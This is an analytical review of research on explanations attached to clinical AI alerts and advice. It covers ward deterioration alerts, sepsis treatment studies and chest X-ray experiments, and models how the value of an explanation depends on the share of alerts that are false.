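At two hospitals in Brisbane, Australia, nurses cannot dismiss a deterioration alert from a screen and must go and assess the patient. The alerts come from the Queensland Adult Deterioration Detection System, a points chart similar to NEWS2. The larger hospital had about 150,000 of these alerts in 2019, for 116,000 admissions. An explanation could not save nurses the first visit, but it could affect whether they call a doctor and what they tell the doctor.

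Blythe, Naicker and colleagues (2024), in *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models*, interviewed 15 nurses and doctors who worked with these alerts. A points chart is easy to explain because anyone can see which vital sign added the points. But the clinicians still lacked information they needed to judge an alert, such as the patient's usual readings, current illnesses and medication. A registrar said that the trend mattered most, because some patients always have abnormal readings. With this information, clinicians could tell when an abnormal reading was chronic or caused by a drug.

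The clinicians also saw a risk of tunnel vision. Blythe and colleagues recommend that a system not suggest a diagnosis before someone has examined the patient. This applies to written explanations such as "this suggests sepsis", which could lead a nurse to settle on a diagnosis before she reaches the bedside.

Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) asked more directly about explanations in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*. They interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units and showed them two patients on a prototype display. The model predicts, up to eight hours ahead, whether an early warning score will set off an alarm. For each patient, the clinicians saw three main reasons for the prediction from each of two explanation methods.

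For the first patient, one method gave the top rank to the vital sign that later triggered the alarm, while the other left it out. For the second patient, both methods included the right vital sign but ranked it differently. The clinicians were not very concerned about such disagreements as long as the alert was accurate.

A nurse on a ward is trying to find out whether an alert is accurate. Rahman and colleagues used only correct alerts, partly to make sure that clinicians would not reject a good alert over a poor explanation. This was sensible for their purpose, but it gave the clinicians no false alerts to catch. "Correct" also meant only that the model had correctly predicted an alarm from an early warning score, and a patient can set off that alarm without ever needing intensive care.

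Half of the clinicians talked about when explanations are needed. Six of them said it depends on how complex the patient or the decision is, and two thought junior staff need them more. Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most when a tool is new, and less once clinicians have learned from experience how useful it is. The TREWS users described a similar process. A nurse can learn from experience how often a system is right, but she is less likely to learn from it whether a particular alert is true, so she may still need a good explanation after she has stopped wanting one. What clinicians say they use can also differ from what they do, as the eye-tracking experiment with intensive-care doctors showed.

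### When clinicians follow part of the advice

*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023) found that classifying responses to AI advice as either following or rejecting it, as most studies do, misses much of what happens. In the study, 24 intensive-care clinicians thought aloud while treating real sepsis cases from past records, with advice from a model called the AI Clinician. The model recommends an amount of intravenous fluid and a dose of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

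The researchers identified four patterns. Some clinicians always ignored the advice, and some always accepted at least part of it. Others considered each recommendation before accepting or overriding it. The rest negotiated, for example by following the advice on fluid but rejecting or delaying the vasopressor. Explanations made clinicians more confident in their decisions and improved their opinion of the AI, but did not seem to change how often they agreed with it. However, a yes-or-no measure of agreement could have hidden an effect if explanations changed which part of the advice clinicians followed.

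In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues then tested how AI advice changes decisions in difficult cases. They gave 228 US critical care physicians up to six written cases each. Five sepsis experts had already rated every possible treatment. The AI advice took one of three forms, assigned at random: a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Each physician also treated one case without AI.

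| Display | Optimal treatment chosen | Result of always following the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 47.1% | |
| Recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The recommended treatment was optimal less than a third of the time. That is close to the PPV of a fairly good ward alert and much lower than the AI's accuracy in most of the earlier experiments. Yet physicians who saw the recommendation did no worse than physicians without AI, and possibly better, though not by a statistically significant margin. They did clearly better than physicians who saw options to avoid.

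This is partly because the physicians adapted the advice. Sivaraman and colleagues arranged the treatments on a grid, with fluid on one axis and vasopressors on the other, and counted how often physicians chose a treatment next to the recommended one. When the advice was poor, 39% chose a neighbouring treatment, compared with 26% of physicians who treated the same cases without AI. When the advice was good, 21% did, compared with 49% without AI. When the advice was poor, neighbouring treatments were much more likely to be optimal than those further away.

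This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the physicians reliably recognized bad advice. The recommendation made them about 19 percentage points more likely overall to choose exactly the treatment it named, and this increase did not differ significantly between good and poor advice. The benefit of moving one step away also depends on where the good treatments were on the grid, and there were only six cases. The experiment varied the form of the advice and not its explanation, so it can't show whether giving reasons would have helped.

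An alert contains no treatment plan to adapt, but clinicians can still choose how strongly to respond. A nurse might repeat one measurement, check the patient again in half an hour, ask for a lactate test or call the emergency team. The pause button in TREWS allows for some of this. In a simpler system, a nurse who decides to check again in half an hour probably clicks "dismiss", and the hospital records the same response for her as for colleagues who did nothing.

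For example, suppose two wards each receive 100 alerts, of which 30 are true, and staff on both wards dismiss 60, including 10 true ones. On the first ward, staff do nothing more for these 60 patients. On the second, an explanation prompts them to recheck one reading for each of 20 of these patients, and they find 7 of the 10 who are deteriorating. Both wards have the same dismissal rate and the same *d′*, although the explanation has helped seven patients. An explanation can also make a false alert more expensive without changing either measure. It might persuade a doctor to order a full set of blood tests when she would otherwise have repeated one reading, and both responses count as acting on the alert.

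Survey answers depend on what clinicians count as a change in patient management. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a 2026 review, cites a survey about a live sepsis warning system in which 30% of nurses but only 9% of providers (doctors and others who can prescribe) said an alert had changed how they managed the patient. Nurses may have acted on more alerts, or they may have counted closer observation as a change when providers counted only new treatment.

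*Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026) goes further. It treats an AI display as a set of separate pieces of information, each of which can influence a clinician's reasoning, and argues against evaluating explanations only by whether people accept right advice and reject wrong advice. This objection seems right for sepsis treatment, where several plans may be reasonable. It is less convincing for alerts, because the patient either was or was not heading for the event, and a response can suit one situation better than the other. Researchers can keep the distinction between true and false alerts if they record what the clinician did next as well as which button she pressed.

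### Explaining dismissals to the people who design alerts

Explanations can also help reduce false alerts before they reach the ward. *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support* (Liu, McCoy and colleagues, 2024) used explanations to work out why staff at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee dismissed alerts. The alerts were mostly not predictions of risk but reminders and safety warnings that follow fixed rules, such as a warning about giving certain painkillers to a pregnant patient.

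The researchers analyzed almost 3 million alerts from 2019 and 2020. Staff had acted on only 12.3% of them. The researchers trained a model to predict whether a user would act on an alert, then used explanation methods to turn the patterns in the data into simple rules. One rule was that staff were unlikely to act on the painkiller warning on the postpartum ward, where the patients have already given birth. The obvious remedy is to stop sending the warning there, which the hospital had already done in August 2020.

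To qualify, a suggestion had to cover alerts with a dismissal rate above 98% and pass several other tests, and 1,727 did. Liu and colleagues classed 96 of them as helpful, 76 because they matched changes to the alerts in the hospital's own records and 20 because clinicians agreed with them. These 96 would have removed 278,807 alerts, or 9.3% of the total. More than nine-tenths of that reduction came from two administrative reminders, one to mark a patient as having arrived in bed and one to finish a list of home medicines. The method clearly found unnecessary interruptions, but the results provide little evidence about false warnings of danger.

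Its main weakness is that it learns which alerts people dismiss, whether or not those alerts are wrong. One suggestion was to stop sending an urgent alert about suicidal patients to staff in one psychiatric department, because they rarely acted on it. The clinicians who reviewed the suggestion rejected it and thought the staff might need retraining. Another suggestion was to switch off a reminder to weigh children at one hospital, where low compliance might also have been a reason for more training.

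The same method could be dangerous with risk alerts. Clinicians using TREWS were more likely to dismiss true alerts at night and for patients without the usual signs of sepsis. A system that learned from those dismissals might suggest silencing alerts in the same situations, hiding patients whom clinicians already miss. To avoid this, designers would have to base the explanations on which alerts proved false given patients' outcomes, rather than on which ones staff dismissed.

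Unlike a nurse with a single alert, designers can compare thousands of patients, wait to see who deteriorated, and test a new rule on old records before they use it. If an explanation shows them that the model keeps reacting to the fact that a test was ordered, they can correct the problem for every later patient. A nurse would have to recognize the same mistake each time, often within minutes. If designers could remove 9.3% of the alerts in the 1,000-patient example without losing a true one, PPV would rise modestly, from 30% to 33%, without ward staff having to read any explanations.

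However, designers can only filter alerts using what is in the record, which doesn't show problems such as a loose probe, so some false alerts will always reach the bedside. Good filtering also removes the obvious mistakes, so the remaining false alerts will tend to look more like true ones. Clinicians may then get worse at telling true alerts from false ones, as measured by *d′*, even though they receive fewer false alerts and their patients are no worse off.

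## What happens when the explanation itself is right or wrong?

False alerts that get through good filtering can still come with an explanation, and explanations vary in quality. Most of the experiments with clinicians compared advice with an explanation to advice without one, as if all saliency maps, or all text explanations, were equally good. But an AI can make the right diagnosis and point to the wrong part of the lung, or make the wrong diagnosis and describe a shadow that is really there. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested how clinicians respond in each situation.

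### Eighty X-rays and four displays

The 85 participants were medical students and doctors, mostly from the United Kingdom and Romania, who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each examined 80 X-rays with advice from an AI. The advice came alone for 20 X-rays, with a saliency map for 20, with a short text for 20, and with both for 20. It always named a single finding, such as pneumonia, and participants answered that the finding was not present, maybe present or definitely present. The top-scoring fifth of participants earned double pay.

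The same image classifier produced the advice in all four displays, but the researchers presented the displays as four different AI models so that a participant's opinion of one would not carry over to the next. A language component trained on real radiology reports wrote the text explanations. Like GPT-4V in the melanoma experiment, it had to justify the classifier's diagnosis, right or wrong.

The AI's advice was right for 56 of the 80 images (70%). Because the AI always reported a finding, all of its wrong advice was false positives. This makes the task more like responding to ward alerts than the tasks in most of the earlier experiments.

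Three experienced radiologists decided by majority vote whether each finding was present. They also rated the correctness of every explanation from 1 to 7. When the advice was wrong, they judged how well the explanation pointed to signs that would be relevant to the suggested diagnosis. An explanation of a wrong diagnosis could therefore get a high rating if it described something real. For the main comparisons, Kayser and colleagues split the explanations at the median rating into two halves, here called good and poor.

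The radiologists agreed only moderately about which findings were present (kappa between 0.45 and 0.50, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The researchers left out images on which one radiologist saw a definite finding and another saw none, but some of the 24 "wrong" diagnoses may still have been defensible.

### Four combinations of advice and explanation

The table gives the study's example of each combination, with an invented alert to match.

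| Advice | Explanation | X-ray case | Similar risk alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Good ("convincing") | The AI correctly found pneumonia, and most participants agreed, especially with text. | The patient is deteriorating, and the explanation lists his rising breathing rate. |
| Right | Poor ("confusing") | The AI correctly found aspiration (inhaled food or fluid), but participants did worse than with no explanation. | The patient is deteriorating, but the explanation lists a normal platelet count. |
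| Wrong | Good ("misleading") | The AI wrongly suggested bleeding into the air sacs, and the explanation led participants to agree. | The patient is stable, and the explanation lists a low blood pressure that is real but comes from his usual tablets. |
| Wrong | Poor ("revealing") | The AI wrongly suggested a partly collapsed lung, and the explanation helped participants to notice the error. | The patient is stable, and the explanation lists a normal platelet count. |

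A poor explanation can help by showing the clinician how little supports the AI's advice. If a saliency map highlights a part of the lung that looks normal, she can see that it gives no evidence for the advice. Fok and Weld thought that feature attributions were best suited to exposing flaws of this kind. The participants' ratings are consistent with this. When they rightly rejected the AI's advice, they found saliency maps more useful the less correct the maps were. This was not true of text explanations, whether alone or combined with a map.

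When advice is wrong, a good explanation makes the error harder to spot. A hazy patch on an X-ray can come from blood, infection or fluid, so an explanation can describe the patch accurately and still support the wrong diagnosis. A clinician who checks the X-ray and finds the patch becomes more confident in that diagnosis.

A visibly poor explanation helps a clinician reject a false alert only if she acts on her doubts. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), some people disagreed with an explanation, for instance because the highlighted keywords seemed meaningless, but followed the AI anyway. They may have assumed the AI had better reasons than the ones it displayed.

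### What the clinicians did

Kayser and colleagues analysed the answers with a mixed-effects model, which estimates the odds that a particular participant will answer correctly on a particular image. Its fixed effects are the factors they wanted to study, which were whether the advice was right, which display the participant saw, how correct the explanation was, and how these factors combine. Its random effects adjust separately for each participant and each image, since some people are more skilled and some X-rays are harder. Without those adjustments, the analysis would treat 80 answers from one good reader as 80 independent pieces of evidence. The variance between images was about five times the variance between participants.

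Across all the images, the four displays did not differ significantly in accuracy. Differences appeared when the researchers grouped the results by whether the advice was right and whether the explanation was good. In the table, "aligned" means a good explanation of right advice or a poor explanation of wrong advice, and "misaligned" means the other two combinations.

| Situation | Comparison | Difference in accuracy, in points | *p* before correction |
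|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice | Text against text plus map | −7.3 | < 0.05 |
| Wrong advice | Text against map | −6.2 | < 0.05 |
| Wrong advice, good explanation | Text against none | −10.1 | < 0.05 |
| Right advice, poor explanation | Text against text plus map | +5.7 | < 0.05 |
| Right advice, poor explanation | Text against map | +6.6 | < 0.05 |
| Misaligned | Map against none | −4.9 | < 0.05 |
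| Misaligned | Text plus map against none | −3.9 | 0.06 |
| Aligned | Text plus map against none | +6.3 | < 0.005 |
| Aligned | Text plus map against text | +7.1 | < 0.005 |
| Aligned | Text plus map against map | +4.5 | < 0.05 |

Text on its own seems to have worked mainly by persuading participants to agree with the AI. They agreed 67.3% of the time when they saw text alone, compared with an average of 63.8% for the other displays. The extra agreement helped them when the advice was right but badly explained, and hurt them when it was wrong. In signal detection terms, their response criterion shifted, but there is no sign that they got better at telling right advice from wrong.

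Text plus a map did better, perhaps because the text describes what to look for and the map shows where, so the reader can check one against the other. It took about as long as text alone (43.1 seconds per image against 42.8), though both took longer than no explanation (36.0). But its advantage depended on alignment, and a hospital can't choose to show only aligned explanations, because it would need to know which advice was wrong, and if it knew that, it could withhold the advice.

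The first of several cautions about these results concerns the number of comparisons. With ten independent comparisons and no real effects, there is still a 40% chance that at least one will have a *p* below 0.05. Kayser and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. They report that some effects were no longer significant, and the only one they name as still significant is the benefit of text plus map when explanation and advice aligned. Their conclusion that text leads to "severe overreliance" is therefore stronger than the evidence supports, but it is still plausible because language-model text showed the same pattern among lay people in the melanoma experiment.

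The researchers also did not assign good and poor explanations at random, but had the software's own explanations rated. An X-ray with faint signs is probably hard for both the clinician to read and the software to explain, so some of the apparent harm from poor explanations of right advice may come from hard images. Comparing the same images with and without an explanation would deal with this. But images shown without an explanation had no rating of their own, so the researchers sorted them by the average rating of the explanations they had in other displays. As a result, the images compared with and without an explanation were not exactly the same.

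The paper also gives inconsistent figures for the gain from aligned text plus map, with 4.3 points in one place and 6.3 points over no explanation in another. The losses of 4.9 and 3.9 points appear beside the 4.3-point figure, so they may not use the same baseline as the rest of the table.

### Birds, insulin and line charts

Nobody appears to have repeated this experiment with clinicians as of October 2026. The nearest comparison is a bird-identification study, *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, 2023). In it, 136 people each tried to identify 12 birds from photographs, first alone and then with an AI's answer and an explanation. Each person saw three birds for each combination of right or wrong advice with a right or wrong explanation. The explanation was a written description for about half of the participants and three similar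 photographs for the rest.

A description counted as wrong if it contained an error about the species the AI had named, such as a grey head on a cerulean warbler. A set of three photographs counted as wrong if at least two showed a different species. In this study, an explanation could therefore count as correct even when the AI had misidentified the bird.

When more expert participants had identified a bird correctly and the AI then contradicted them, they kept their own answer only 29% of the time if the AI's three photographs showed the species it named, compared with 57% if the photographs showed a different species. Matching photographs were useful when the AI was right. Less expert participants who had started with a wrong answer switched to the AI's correct one 26 percentage points more often when the photographs matched. Experts did so 16 points more often, although that difference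 could be due to chance.

Kayser and colleagues found the same pattern with saliency maps, and in both studies the correctness of a text made less difference than the correctness of a picture. One likely reason is that errors in text are harder to see. Anyone can notice that three photographs show three different birds, but only someone who knows cerulean warblers will notice that a description gets the head colour wrong. Similarly, a nurse can see at once that a listed reading is normal, but a fluent sentence about "a pattern consistent with early sepsis" gives her less to check.

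Some of the wrong photographs helped in a different way, by revealing the right answer. In one case, the AI called a Tennessee warbler an orange-crowned warbler, but all three photographs showed Tennessee warblers. An expert who had already written "Tennessee warbler" would have seen her answer confirmed. *Imperfections of XAI* (Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues) also examines incorrect explanations, but it is by the same six researchers and appears to draw on the same experiment, so it probably isn't independent confirmation.

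Clinicians took part in a smaller test of faulty explanations. He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, asked eight doctors in China to choose insulin doses for 40 hospital patients. The doctors worked first alone, then with the AI's recommended dose, and then with the dose and an explanation, with at least a week between rounds. Their average error, measured against the doses chosen by an expert panel, fell from 1.14 units to 1.01 and then to 0.89. The second drop, after the explanation was added, was not statistically significant.

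In a further 10 cases, the researchers still showed the AI's dose but shuffled the explanation, attaching its weights to the wrong features without telling the doctors. Experts checked that none of the shuffled reasons made clinical sense. The benefit of the explanation shrank and in some cases reversed, mostly among the four junior doctors.

This fits the "confusing" combination, in which a poor explanation spoils good advice. However, He and colleagues did not separate correct dose recommendations from wrong ones, so their test can't show whether a faulty explanation ever helped a doctor reject a bad dose. Their measure of benefit also combined accuracy with confidence, so an explanation may have scored worse when its nonsense sensibly made a doctor less sure of the dose. The result is suggestive at most, because the study had only eight doctors and ten cases, and everyone saw the conditions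 in the same order.

The researchers made their good explanations by adding rules that pushed them towards accepted medical knowledge, and experts' ratings of correctness improved. In one example, a patient's insulin before lunch had been cut from 6 units to 3, and his blood sugar after lunch had risen from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L. A doctor would see that as a reason to give more insulin. The original explanation counted it as a reason to give less, and the new rule reversed this.

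The rule changed the explanation but not the dosing model. If the model did lower the dose in response to the rise in blood sugar, the original explanation was faithful and would have exposed a dangerous mistake that the revised one hides. If the original explanation misdescribed the model, the rule may have made it more accurate. The paper doesn't establish which is true. Developers who revise explanations until experts approve of them risk hiding the model's mistakes.

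Unlike these experiments, *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied faithfulness. It used a simulated AI that sorted line charts into two classes. A heat map marked the part of each chart that had supposedly decided the AI's answer, and the marked part overlapped with the part that actually decided it by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. The 200 participants had to predict the AI's answer from the chart and the heat map.

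Participants' predictions were worse at 70% and 55% faithfulness than at 100%, but no worse at 55% than at 70%, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with perfectly faithful heat maps, only some participants predicted much better than chance. The task is useful here because its charts look more like a patient's vital signs than pictures of birds or X-rays do. But it measured whether participants understood the AI, and they never had to reject its advice.

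Wrong explanations may also affect people after the decision is made. Spitzer, Holstein and Morrison (2025) report that wrong explanations harmed people's reasoning and their knowledge of how to do the task. According to Baer and colleagues, the participants in that study, who classified architectural styles, also did worse when they later worked without the AI. A junior nurse who learns from the reasons attached to alerts could pick up bad habits in the same way.

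### The explanations people prefer

After the X-ray task, Kayser and colleagues asked participants to rank the four displays. Text alone had the best average rank, at 1.85, followed by text plus map at 2.05, no explanation at 2.98 and the saliency map at 3.11. Text plus map got slightly more first places than text (40.0% against 38.9%), but over a third of participants put it third or last. Text also scored highest on all five qualities in the questionnaire, including trust and transparency. Participants estimated that the AI with saliency maps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although both were equally accurate.

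A hospital that chose its explanations by asking staff might therefore choose text alone, even though participants in this study were worst at rejecting wrong advice when shown only text. The ratings had some value, since participants found explanations more useful on the images they got right. But they also found them more useful when they agreed with the AI, so they could also give a good rating to a persuasive explanation of a false finding.

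Other studies have found the same gap. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), users valued explanations of an AI's advice about shift plans, but the explanations did not significantly change how much of the advice they accepted or how confident they were. Eye tracking showed that users looked more at the explanation and less at the plan, which suggests reading the explanation partly replaced checking the plan.

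People's ratings of their own experience may be least informative when the explanations are flawed. In the line-chart experiment, these ratings matched how well people predicted what the AI would do only when the heat maps were fully correct. This is a reason to be cautious about interviews such as those by Rahman and colleagues, in which clinicians were not very concerned about conflicting explanations as long as the alert was accurate.

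### From X-rays to ward alerts

The AI in the X-ray study was wrong 30% of the time, while alerts on many wards are wrong 70% of the time or more. Most of the earlier experiments also used AI that was wrong much less often than ward alerts. Kayser and colleagues found that when the advice was wrong, accuracy was 7.3 points lower with text alone than with text plus map, although the displays were about even overall. If they were exactly even, text alone must have been about 3 points better when the advice was right. If clinicians responded the same way to advice that was right only 30% of the time, their overall accuracy would be about 4 points lower with text alone. Staff who are used to false alerts would probably be more sceptical, but nobody has measured how that scepticism interacts with the quality of the explanation.

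The four combinations would probably also occur in different proportions. In the X-ray study, explanations of wrong advice generally contained much less correct information than explanations of right advice, so a poor explanation was some evidence of an error. But the explanation of a false alert often lists accurate, worrying readings, which puts it in the misleading combination. Revealing explanations, which helped people most to reject wrong advice, may be rare on a ward unless a loose probe or some other obvious fault caused the alert.

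It is also unclear whether a short list of readings, the usual explanation of an alert, works more like a text explanation or a saliency map. The list consists of words and numbers and can read like an argument, but a nurse can check each item quickly, as she could a highlighted region. If ease of checking is what matters, short lists should work more like saliency maps, and their correctness should make a larger difference than it does for text.

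Participants in the X-ray study spent about 40 seconds on each image and, as in most earlier experiments, had no patient to examine. The researchers also seem to have counted "maybe present" as agreement with the AI, so a participant who doubted a false finding but didn't rule it out would have been marked wrong. A nurse with the same doubts about an alert could check again later.

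## Why can explanation quality not be assessed apart from model quality?

In the X-ray study, a good explanation helped clinicians when the AI was right and misled them when it was wrong. Kayser and colleagues therefore had to analyse the correctness of the explanation and of the advice together. Their statistical model fitted the answers significantly better when it included explanation correctness, and its combinations with the display and the correctness of the advice, than when it left all of these out (*p* = 0.005). The comparison removed several factors at once, so it doesn't show how much any one combination mattered. But it is a reason to doubt that a single grade for an explanation can hold whether or not the AI is right.

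Grading explanations separately from the model has three problems. First, experts tend to mark down a faithful explanation of a bad prediction, even though that explanation could expose the error. Second, a score based only on correct predictions provides no information about false alerts. Third, even when researchers know how an explanation changes clinicians' behaviour, its value depends on the mix of true and false alerts that the model sends.

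### A faithful explanation of a bad prediction looks bad

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) deliberately built a faulty model so they would know what a faithful explanation of it should show. They trained an image classifier to distinguish birds from dogs, but pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. When they tested it on skies and forests without animals, it still sorted 97% of them by background, which showed that it had learned to recognize the scenery. Attribution maps for this classifier put much of their weight on the background, as faithful explanations should.

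An expert who judged these maps by whether they highlighted the animal would rate them poorly, blaming the explanation for the classifier's fault. The expert would rate an unfaithful map higher if it neatly outlined the animal, even though it would hide that fault.

The same could happen with the man with pneumonia. A rater looking for signs of worsening would probably reject "lactate test ordered", although that input accounted for half of the rise in his estimated risk. Hardt and colleagues excluded some inputs before the rating began. One was red cell distribution width, a measure of how much red blood cells vary in size, which is often used in predictive models but not well understood. Excluding such inputs makes sense for a display that a doctor has to read quickly, but if one of them caused a false alert, she would see three better-known results and never learn about it.

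Unless researchers introduced a fault deliberately, it can be impossible to tell whether it lies in the model or the explanation. Afroogh and colleagues describe a neuroradiology study in which a language model chose imaging protocols and a gradient-based method highlighted the words behind each choice. Deleting the highlighted words made the model perform much worse, so the model relied on them. But experts found that the method often missed the clinically decisive terms and gave too much weight to generic ones.

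Afroogh and colleagues offer three possible reasons. The model may have relied on the wrong words, which the method correctly identified. The method may have misrepresented the model. The deletion test may have found only a few of the words that the model used. They conclude that nobody can tell which is true, although elsewhere they describe the case as one of misleading explanations. The evidence doesn't support that stronger claim, and the deletion test counts somewhat against it. The experts' verdict shows only that something was wrong with the combination of model and explanation.

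### Scores from correct predictions leave out false alerts

Hardt and colleagues' kidney test included only patients who had the injury, so it could not show what the explanations would look like for patients who didn't. In an invented example, two methods each show three results with every alert. On true alerts, both show three signs of worsening. On false alerts, the first method still shows three worrying results, while the second shows one worrying result and two normal ones. A test limited to patients with the injury would not reveal this difference.

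Suppose the model catches 40 deteriorating patients, as in the 1,000-patient example, and sends 19 false alerts at 98% specificity, 95 at 90% or 190 at 80%. The table shows the share of chosen results that a rater would accept as signs of worsening.

| Method | True alerts only | All alerts, 19 false | All alerts, 95 false | All alerts, 190 false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always finds worrying results | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
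| Finds fewer on false alerts | 100% | 79% | 53% | 45% |

Only the second method gives the clinician a clue that an alert is false. The two methods would score the same in a test on true alerts, and the first would score higher in a test on all alerts. The second method's average also falls from 79% to 45% as the model gets worse, although the method hasn't changed. A hospital therefore can't compare its score with one from a hospital with a different PPV.

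Real explanations can also look normal when the model isn't making the mistake in question. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers to estimate bone age from hand X-rays. For one classifier, they added a hospital's tag to every training image from a child who had not reached puberty, so that it learned to rely on the tag. They then compared its explanations with those from a sound classifier on images without the tag. None of the explanation methods they tested could conclusively reveal the fault. Someone who reviewed only explanations of successful alerts might likewise see nothing wrong with a model that also reacts to irrelevant details.

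Explanations may be less faithful to the model in doubtful cases than in clear ones. Afroogh and colleagues point out that explanations from a second, simpler model tend to be least accurate near the original model's decision boundary, where cases are least clear. If the same is true near an alert threshold, borderline alerts would have the least faithful explanations. These alerts are also more likely to be false than alerts far above the threshold, provided the risk estimates are reasonably accurate. A faithfulness score measured on clear cases would then overstate how faithful explanations are for borderline alerts, which most need explaining.

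### The value of an explanation depends on the mix of alerts

Suppose a hospital knows exactly how an explanation changes its clinicians' behaviour. Let *B* be the benefit of acting on a true alert, after subtracting the cost of the visit, and let *C* be the cost of acting on a false one. If the explanation makes clinicians more likely to act on true alerts, the hospital gains *B* for each extra response. If it makes them more likely to act on false alerts, the hospital loses *C* each time. On average,

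net change per alert = PPV × *B* × (change in the share of true alerts acted on) − (1 − PPV) × *C* × (change in the share of false alerts acted on).

This formula can compare the two explanations from the earlier signal detection example. With the persuasive explanation, clinicians acted on 10 percentage points more of the true alerts and 12.5 points more of the false ones. With the discriminating explanation, they acted on the same share of true alerts and 15 points fewer of the false ones. Suppose that *B* = 3*C*, so one useful visit offsets three wasted ones. With 40 true and 95 false alerts, the persuasive explanation gains 40 × 3*C* × 0.10 = 12*C* and loses 95 × *C* × 0.125, or about 11.9*C*, for a net gain of about 0.1*C*.

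The table gives the totals for all three models, in units of *C*.

| Specificity | True and false alerts | PPV | Persuasive explanation | Discriminating explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 40 and 19 | 68% | +9.6 | +2.9 |
| 90% | 40 and 95 | 30% | +0.1 | +14.3 |
| 80% | 40 and 190 | 17% | −11.8 | +28.5 |

The explanations and their effects on clinicians are the same in every row, but their ranking reverses as the model becomes less specific. With the most specific model, persuasion is more than three times as beneficial as discrimination, because most alerts are true and there are few false ones to dismiss. With the least specific model, persuasion does harm, while discrimination is ten times as beneficial as it was with the most specific model. A researcher who compared the two explanations at a hospital with a PPV of 68% would therefore recommend persuasion, which would do harm at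 a hospital with a PPV of 17%.

The persuasive explanation breaks even when its gains equal its losses:

PPV / (1 − PPV) = (*C* × 0.125) / (*B* × 0.10) = 0.125 / 0.30 ≈ 0.42.

The persuasive explanation breaks even at a PPV of about 29%. The best of the six scores compared at Yale New Haven had a PPV per stay of 27% at its high threshold, so the persuasive explanation would make a small loss there. The discriminating explanation is better than the persuasive one when PPV is below about 48%.

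These figures depend heavily on how much a useful visit is worth.

| Benefit of acting on a true alert | Persuasion breaks even at a PPV of | Discrimination is better below a PPV of |
|---|---|---|
| *B* = *C* | 56% | 73% |
| *B* = 3*C* | 29% | 48% |
| *B* = 10*C* | 11% | 22% |

A ratio of three may well be too low, because a visit that prevents a cardiac arrest is worth far more than three short trips to the bedside. But many visits to deteriorating patients change nothing, and a false alert can have consequences beyond a short visit. Two hospitals could use the same model and explanation, get the same responses from staff, and still reasonably disagree about whether the explanation was worth having.

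### When staff adapt to false alerts

Clinicians' response to alerts probably depends on how many are false, although the calculation so far has assumed that it does not. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, call the loss of response to unreliable alarms the cry-wolf effect. Hardt and colleagues warn that too many false alerts can lead to fatigue, and cite an observational study of monitor alarms in intensive care. The low response of the Copenhagen dispatchers, and of the US hospital staff who reportedly acknowledged 13% of their sepsis alerts, is also consistent with this effect.

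Neither of the last two examples shows how much of the low response came from false alerts. To isolate the effect, researchers would have to vary the share of false alerts and keep everything else the same.

Some of this discounting is also sensible, so responding less to a worse model isn't necessarily a sign of fatigue. When *B* = 3*C*, a response is worthwhile on average only if the alert has at least a 25% chance of being true. At a PPV of 17%, a nurse should therefore dismiss an alert unless something about the patient worries her, while at 68% she should act unless something reassures her.

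To see how adaptation changes the calculation, suppose clinicians act on 95% of true alerts from the best model, 70% from the middle one and 30% from the worst. Their *d′* stays at 0.78, so they tell true alerts from false ones equally well with all three models. With the worst model, they would act on about 10% of false alerts and 13% of all alerts, which happens to match the rate reported for the US health system. Suppose also that, for all three models, the persuasive explanation lowers the response criterion by the same amount, and the discriminating one raises *d′* to 1.20 without changing the share of true alerts clinicians act on.

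| PPV | Acted on without explanation: true, false | Persuasive explanation | Discriminating explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | 95%, 81% | +1.6 | +2.6 |
| 30% | 70%, 40% | +0.1 | +14.3 |
| 17% | 30%, 10% | +1.6 | +10.3 |

With the worst model, persuasion now does slightly more good than harm, because staff have become so reluctant to respond that the extra visits it prompts reach enough patients who need them. The discriminating explanation loses almost two-thirds of its benefit, because staff already dismiss nine out of ten false alerts without it.

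The discriminating explanation is now better with all three models, but if clinicians acted on 85% of the best model's true alerts instead of 95%, the persuasive explanation would again be better for that model, by 5.3 to 3.2. The model therefore affects the value of an explanation by setting the mix of true and false alerts and, over time, by changing how willing staff are to respond before they have read any explanation.

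Persuasive explanations might also lose their effect over time. With the worst model, they would prompt about 17 extra visits, about 12 of them to patients who were not deteriorating. Staff who had learned to discount the alerts could learn to discount the explanations too.

### What researchers can test without clinicians

There is still a good case for scoring explanations separately. An explanation can be faithful to a model's calculation even when the calculation is wrong, and researchers can test faithfulness on a computer without taking up clinicians' time or waiting for patients' outcomes. They should identify broken explanation methods before nurses have to rely on them.

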